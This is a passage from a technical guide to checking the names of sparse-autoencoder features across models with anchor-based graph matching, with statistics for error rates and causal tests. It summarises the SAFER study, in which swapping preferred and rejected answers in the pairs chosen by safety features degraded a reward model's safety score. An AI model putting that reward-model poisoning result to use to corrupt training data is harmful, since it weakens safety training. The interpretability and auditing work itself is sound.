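Suppose a method names 99% of the features correctly. If errors were independent and equally likely for every feature, the chance that all twenty of the auditor's features were right would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. In practice, errors are concentrated among features with few shared relations, and features with no shared relations can't be identified from the graph.

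In a dictionary of 16,384 features, 99% accuracy means about 164 wrong names. If all of these are among the 820 features with the fewest shared edges, one in five names in that group is wrong. If five of the auditor's twenty features are in that group, the probability that all twenty names are right is 33%, and it falls to about 1% if all twenty are in the group.

The evidence on whether safety-relevant features have few relations is indirect. In GPT-2, features that didn't reappear across training runs fired less than half as often as stable ones, but that comparison covered all kinds of features. The study of safety features described next doesn't report how often they fire or how many relations they have. The auditor therefore has to count each important feature's shared edges across two training runs, as described earlier.

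### How SAFER selected safety features

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for safety features in reward models, which score answers and are used to train language models. They trained two reward models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs of answers, each with one marked as preferred. They then trained an SAE with 16,384 features on each model's activations, using general text first and then the preference data.

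For each feature, they added up its activations over the preferred answers (h⁺) and over the rejected ones (h⁻), and calculated

score = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C),

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features. A large positive score means that the feature is more active in preferred answers, and a large negative score means the opposite. GPT-4o then rated the highest-scoring features for relevance to safety from 1 to 5, and Shi and colleagues used 32 features with the top rating. On 500 randomly chosen features, GPT-4o and human annotators gave the same rating more than 80% of the time and never differed by more than two points.

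The constant C prevents tiny activations from producing extreme scores, but it also makes rare features hard to find. If C is 100, a feature with totals of 300 and 100 scores 0.40. A rare feature with totals of 3 and 0 scores only 0.03, even though it fires only in preferred answers. An auditor looking for rare features should rank them only against features with similar total activation.

A top rating also doesn't show whether a feature represents unsafe content or refusals, because both receive the same rating. Feature 11702 was more active in rejected answers, so Shi and colleagues grouped it with the features linked to unsafe behaviour. But both GPT-4o and a human described it as about avoiding harm. Someone who wants to monitor unsafe behaviour needs a more precise label than "safety-related".

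To test the 32 features together, Shi and colleagues used them to choose training examples. They gave each pair of answers a score based on these features, swapped the preferred and rejected answers in the 5% of pairs with the highest scores, and trained the reward model again. They did the same with pairs chosen in other ways. These are the results for the smaller model on a standard test of safety and general chat:

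| Pairs swapped | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 89.4 |
| Random pairs | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Chosen by GPT-4o-mini | 91.9 | 76.8 |
| Chosen by the reward model's own scores | 77.7 | 57.5 |
| Chosen by the 32 features | 71.8 | 91.3 |

The features picked out pairs that matter for safety and not for chat. They also helped clean the data. Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised safety from 92.3 to 94.2, while removing random pairs raised it to 93.0.

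These tests show that the features as a group can recognise examples relevant to safety, but not what any single feature does inside the model. To test one feature's effect, Shi and colleagues multiplied the activation of feature 3389, which is active when an answer refuses to do harm, by five. This raised the average score of 20 preferred answers about safety by 1.04, but changed the average score of 20 ordinary chat answers by only 0.02. The chat score changed little partly because the feature is almost inactive in those answers, so multiplying it has little effect. Shi and colleagues also didn't compare the feature with random ones.

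The SAE's training data also mattered. When Shi and colleagues left out its training on preference data and swapped 0.5% of pairs, the safety score fell only to 91.1, compared with 83.1 for the full method. A dictionary trained on general text may therefore represent safety concepts less clearly. With the full method, even randomly chosen features received a wide range of safety ratings, so safety-relevant features are probably much more common in its dictionary than in an ordinary one.

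### Hiding anchors and predicting them

The most direct check is to hide the matches of some anchors, run the algorithm with the rest, and count how many of the hidden matches it recovers. This slightly underestimates the final accuracy, because the algorithm has fewer anchors than it will in the final run.

The number of hidden anchors determines how low an error rate we can infer from a perfect result. If a share e of the names is wrong, k random checks will all come out right with probability (1 − e)ᵏ. With e = 5%, this probability falls below 5% at 59 checks, since 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. So if 59 random checks find no error, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. At the same confidence, it takes 299 error-free checks to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3/e to show that it is below any small e.

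If no errors are allowed, a matching with a true error rate of 1% would pass 59 checks only 55% of the time. Making 93 checks and allowing one error gives the same guarantee that the error rate is below 5%, and that matching would pass 76% of the time. Guaranteeing an error rate below 1% takes 473 checks if one error is allowed.

The guarantee applies only to the set of features that the auditor sampled from. In a dictionary of 16,384 features, an error rate just below 1% still allows about 160 wrong names, which could include the names of all twenty features the auditor needs. A random sample of 299 would probably contain none of the twenty. With only twenty features, the auditor should check every one. For a larger group, such as 2,000 features related to security, the auditor should draw the sample from that group.

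Convenient anchors break the guarantee because they aren't a random sample. People tend to verify features that fire often and have obvious meanings, and these are also the easiest to match. Suppose 80% of features are easy, with an error rate of 0.1%, and 20% are hard, with an error rate of 40%. Then about 8% of all names are wrong. If all 59 checks are on easy features, the chance of finding no errors is 94%, compared with 0.7% for a random sample.

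Dropping features that the reviewers can't interpret has the same effect, so those features should count as errors or as a separate category with no guarantee. Reviewers should describe a feature before they see its proposed name, because it's easy to agree with a plausible name. If they notice only 80% of wrong names, 59 checks that find no errors show that the error rate is below about 6% instead of 5%. Anyone who uses hidden anchors to choose a threshold or an algorithm needs new ones for the final test.

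### Rerunning with different anchors

Agterberg and colleagues found that their results for the high-school networks depended on the choice of anchors. To check for this, the auditor can run the algorithm ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the anchors each time, and record the top candidates for each important feature. The auditor should re-examine any match that changes between runs.

A match can stay the same when a tenth of the anchors are left out and still be wrong, because the anchors may all come from labels that share a mistake. A more informative check is to run the algorithm on separate sets of anchors from different people or methods, such as one set found with labelled texts and another found by comparing feature directions.

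### Comparing alignment strength with chance

Alignment strength measures how well a naming fits the two graphs. Fishkind, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment Strength and Correlation for Graphs*, define it as

1 − (disagreements under this naming) / (average disagreements over all namings).

Alignment strength is 1 if the graphs agree perfectly and 0 if the naming is no better than average. In the earlier example with 10,000 features, the true naming left about 160,000 disagreements and an average one about 794,000, so the true naming's alignment strength is 0.80. We can calculate the average without listing the namings. If the graphs have edge densities d₁ and d₂, the average share of pairs that disagree is d₁(1 − d₂) + (1 − d₁)d₂.

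For the true naming, Fishkind and colleagues prove that alignment strength approaches a quantity they call the total correlation, ρ, where

1 − ρ = (1 − ρₑ)(1 − ρₕ).

Here ρₑ is the correlation between corresponding edges, and ρₕ measures how much edge probability varies across pairs of features. Increasing either one makes the graphs more alike. When all pairs have the same edge probability, ρₕ is zero and only ρₑ matters.

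A positive alignment strength doesn't show that a naming is right, because there are so many namings that some fit much better than average by luck, and the algorithm searches for the best fit. In *The Phantom Alignment Strength Conjecture*, Fishkind, Parker and colleagues (2021) call this lucky fit phantom alignment strength and conjecture that its level depends only on the number of unnamed nodes, the number of anchors and the edge density. If the total correlation is above this level, the best-fitting naming should be the true one, and its alignment strength should be close to the total correlation. Otherwise, the best-fitting naming should be very different from the true one, and its alignment strength should stay at the phantom level. SGM may need a higher correlation to succeed, especially with few anchors, because it doesn't always find the best-fitting naming.

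One can find the phantom level by generating two unrelated random graphs with the same number of nodes, anchors and edges as the real ones, and matching them with the same algorithm. The calculation should leave out edges that involve anchors, because the anchors' matches are correct by assumption and would raise the score. For graphs with no anchors and a density of 0.1, the curve that Fishkind and colleagues fitted gives a phantom level of about 0.14 for 1,000 nodes and 0.07 for 4,000. The level can be much higher in very small graphs, and averaged about 0.44 in graphs with 15 anchors, 15 unnamed nodes and a density of 0.5.

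The comparison was informative on real networks. For the English and French Wikipedia articles, where anchors had helped SGM a lot, the gap between the measured strength and the phantom level widened as the number of anchors rose from 0 to 50. For the worm's neurons, which SGM had mostly matched wrongly, the gap stayed small even with 200 anchors.

The conjecture is unproven and covers only graphs with densities between about 0.05 and 0.95. The example feature graphs, with a density of 0.008, are too sparse. Real feature graphs also have topics and hubs, so two unrelated feature graphs may agree more by chance than two simple random graphs do. Fishkind and colleagues suggest generating the comparison graphs with the same groups and densities as the real ones. SGM is too slow for a whole dictionary, so the comparison is most practical for a topic of about a thousand features.

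The overall score can also be good when one group of features is impossible to match. Fishkind and colleagues built graphs in which 20% of the nodes all had the same edge probabilities, while the edge probabilities among the other 80% varied widely. When corresponding edges were otherwise independent, the total correlation was still 0.23, about twice the phantom level of 0.12, although nothing distinguished the nodes in the smaller group from one another. The auditor should therefore check each important feature separately. In the example dictionary, a correct match keeps about 80% of a feature's edges to correctly named features. A wrong match keeps less than 1%, or about 24% if both features belong to the same dense topic.

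### Testing the feature's effect

All these checks could pass even if two parallel families of features had been swapped, because a swap can fit the graph's edges perfectly. To get evidence that doesn't come from the graph, the auditor can remove the feature on inputs where it is active, add it where it isn't, and compare the effects with those of the labelled feature in the reference model. Changing random features by the same amount shows how much of the effect comes merely from disturbing the model.

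Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for a behaviour, and inserting it tests whether it is sufficient. A feature can be sufficient without being necessary, for example when other features produce the same behaviour. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, uses both tests on an image generator. Baker ranks SAE features for a concept such as "horses", then looks for the smallest set that gives a classifier at least 95% of the accuracy on held-out images that it would have with every feature. Baker then uses that set to remove the concept from some images and add it to others. The final test uses finished images, because later parts of the generator can restore a concept that was removed earlier. Later layers of a language model could do the same, so an auditor should judge the text the model writes as well as the activations in one layer.

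### When to stop

For a short list of important features, the auditor can stop adding anchors for a feature once it meets three conditions:

1. The same target feature comes first in at least nine of the ten runs with different anchors.
2. A reviewer who hasn't seen the proposed name gives an equivalent description, based on texts that activate the feature and similar texts that don't.
3. Removing or adding the feature has the expected effect, and a clearly larger one than random features have.

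The figure of nine in ten is a judgement, and stricter limits make sense where a wrong name would be dangerous.

For a larger group, the auditor can accept the match if a random sample contains no errors, but repeated attempts weaken this rule. Suppose the auditor checks 59 features, finds an error, adds anchors and tries again with 59 new ones. If the error rate stays at 5%, the chance of passing within three attempts is 14%. To keep the overall risk below 5%, the auditor can allow a risk of 2.5% on the first attempt and halve it on each later one. The first three samples then need 72, 86 and 99 features.

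It also helps to decide in advance when to stop using the graph. If a feature has almost no shared edges, or if several new anchors among its neighbours don't change its ranking, more anchors are unlikely to help. The auditor should then look for the feature with labelled texts or a linear map, try another kind of relation, or record that no match was found.

### Which feature to label next

If a shortlist is short enough, the best next step is to inspect it. This may settle the match directly, and a confirmed match becomes an anchor for the other important features.

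If two candidates, A and B, remain hard to tell apart, the most useful new anchor has an edge to only one of them. Suppose the new anchor has an edge to A but not B in the target. In the example dictionary, the odds shift towards A by a factor of about 500 if the anchor also has an edge to the feature of interest in the reference, and towards B by a factor of about five if it doesn't. Within the dense topic, the factors are about 13 and five. An anchor with edges to both candidates or to neither would leave the odds almost unchanged.

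When several such anchors are available, the auditor should prefer those whose edges survived best between training runs and those that help with more than one important feature. Anchors chosen this way aren't a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the error rate. For that, the auditor has to reserve part of the labelling budget for randomly chosen features and keep them out of the matching until the final test.
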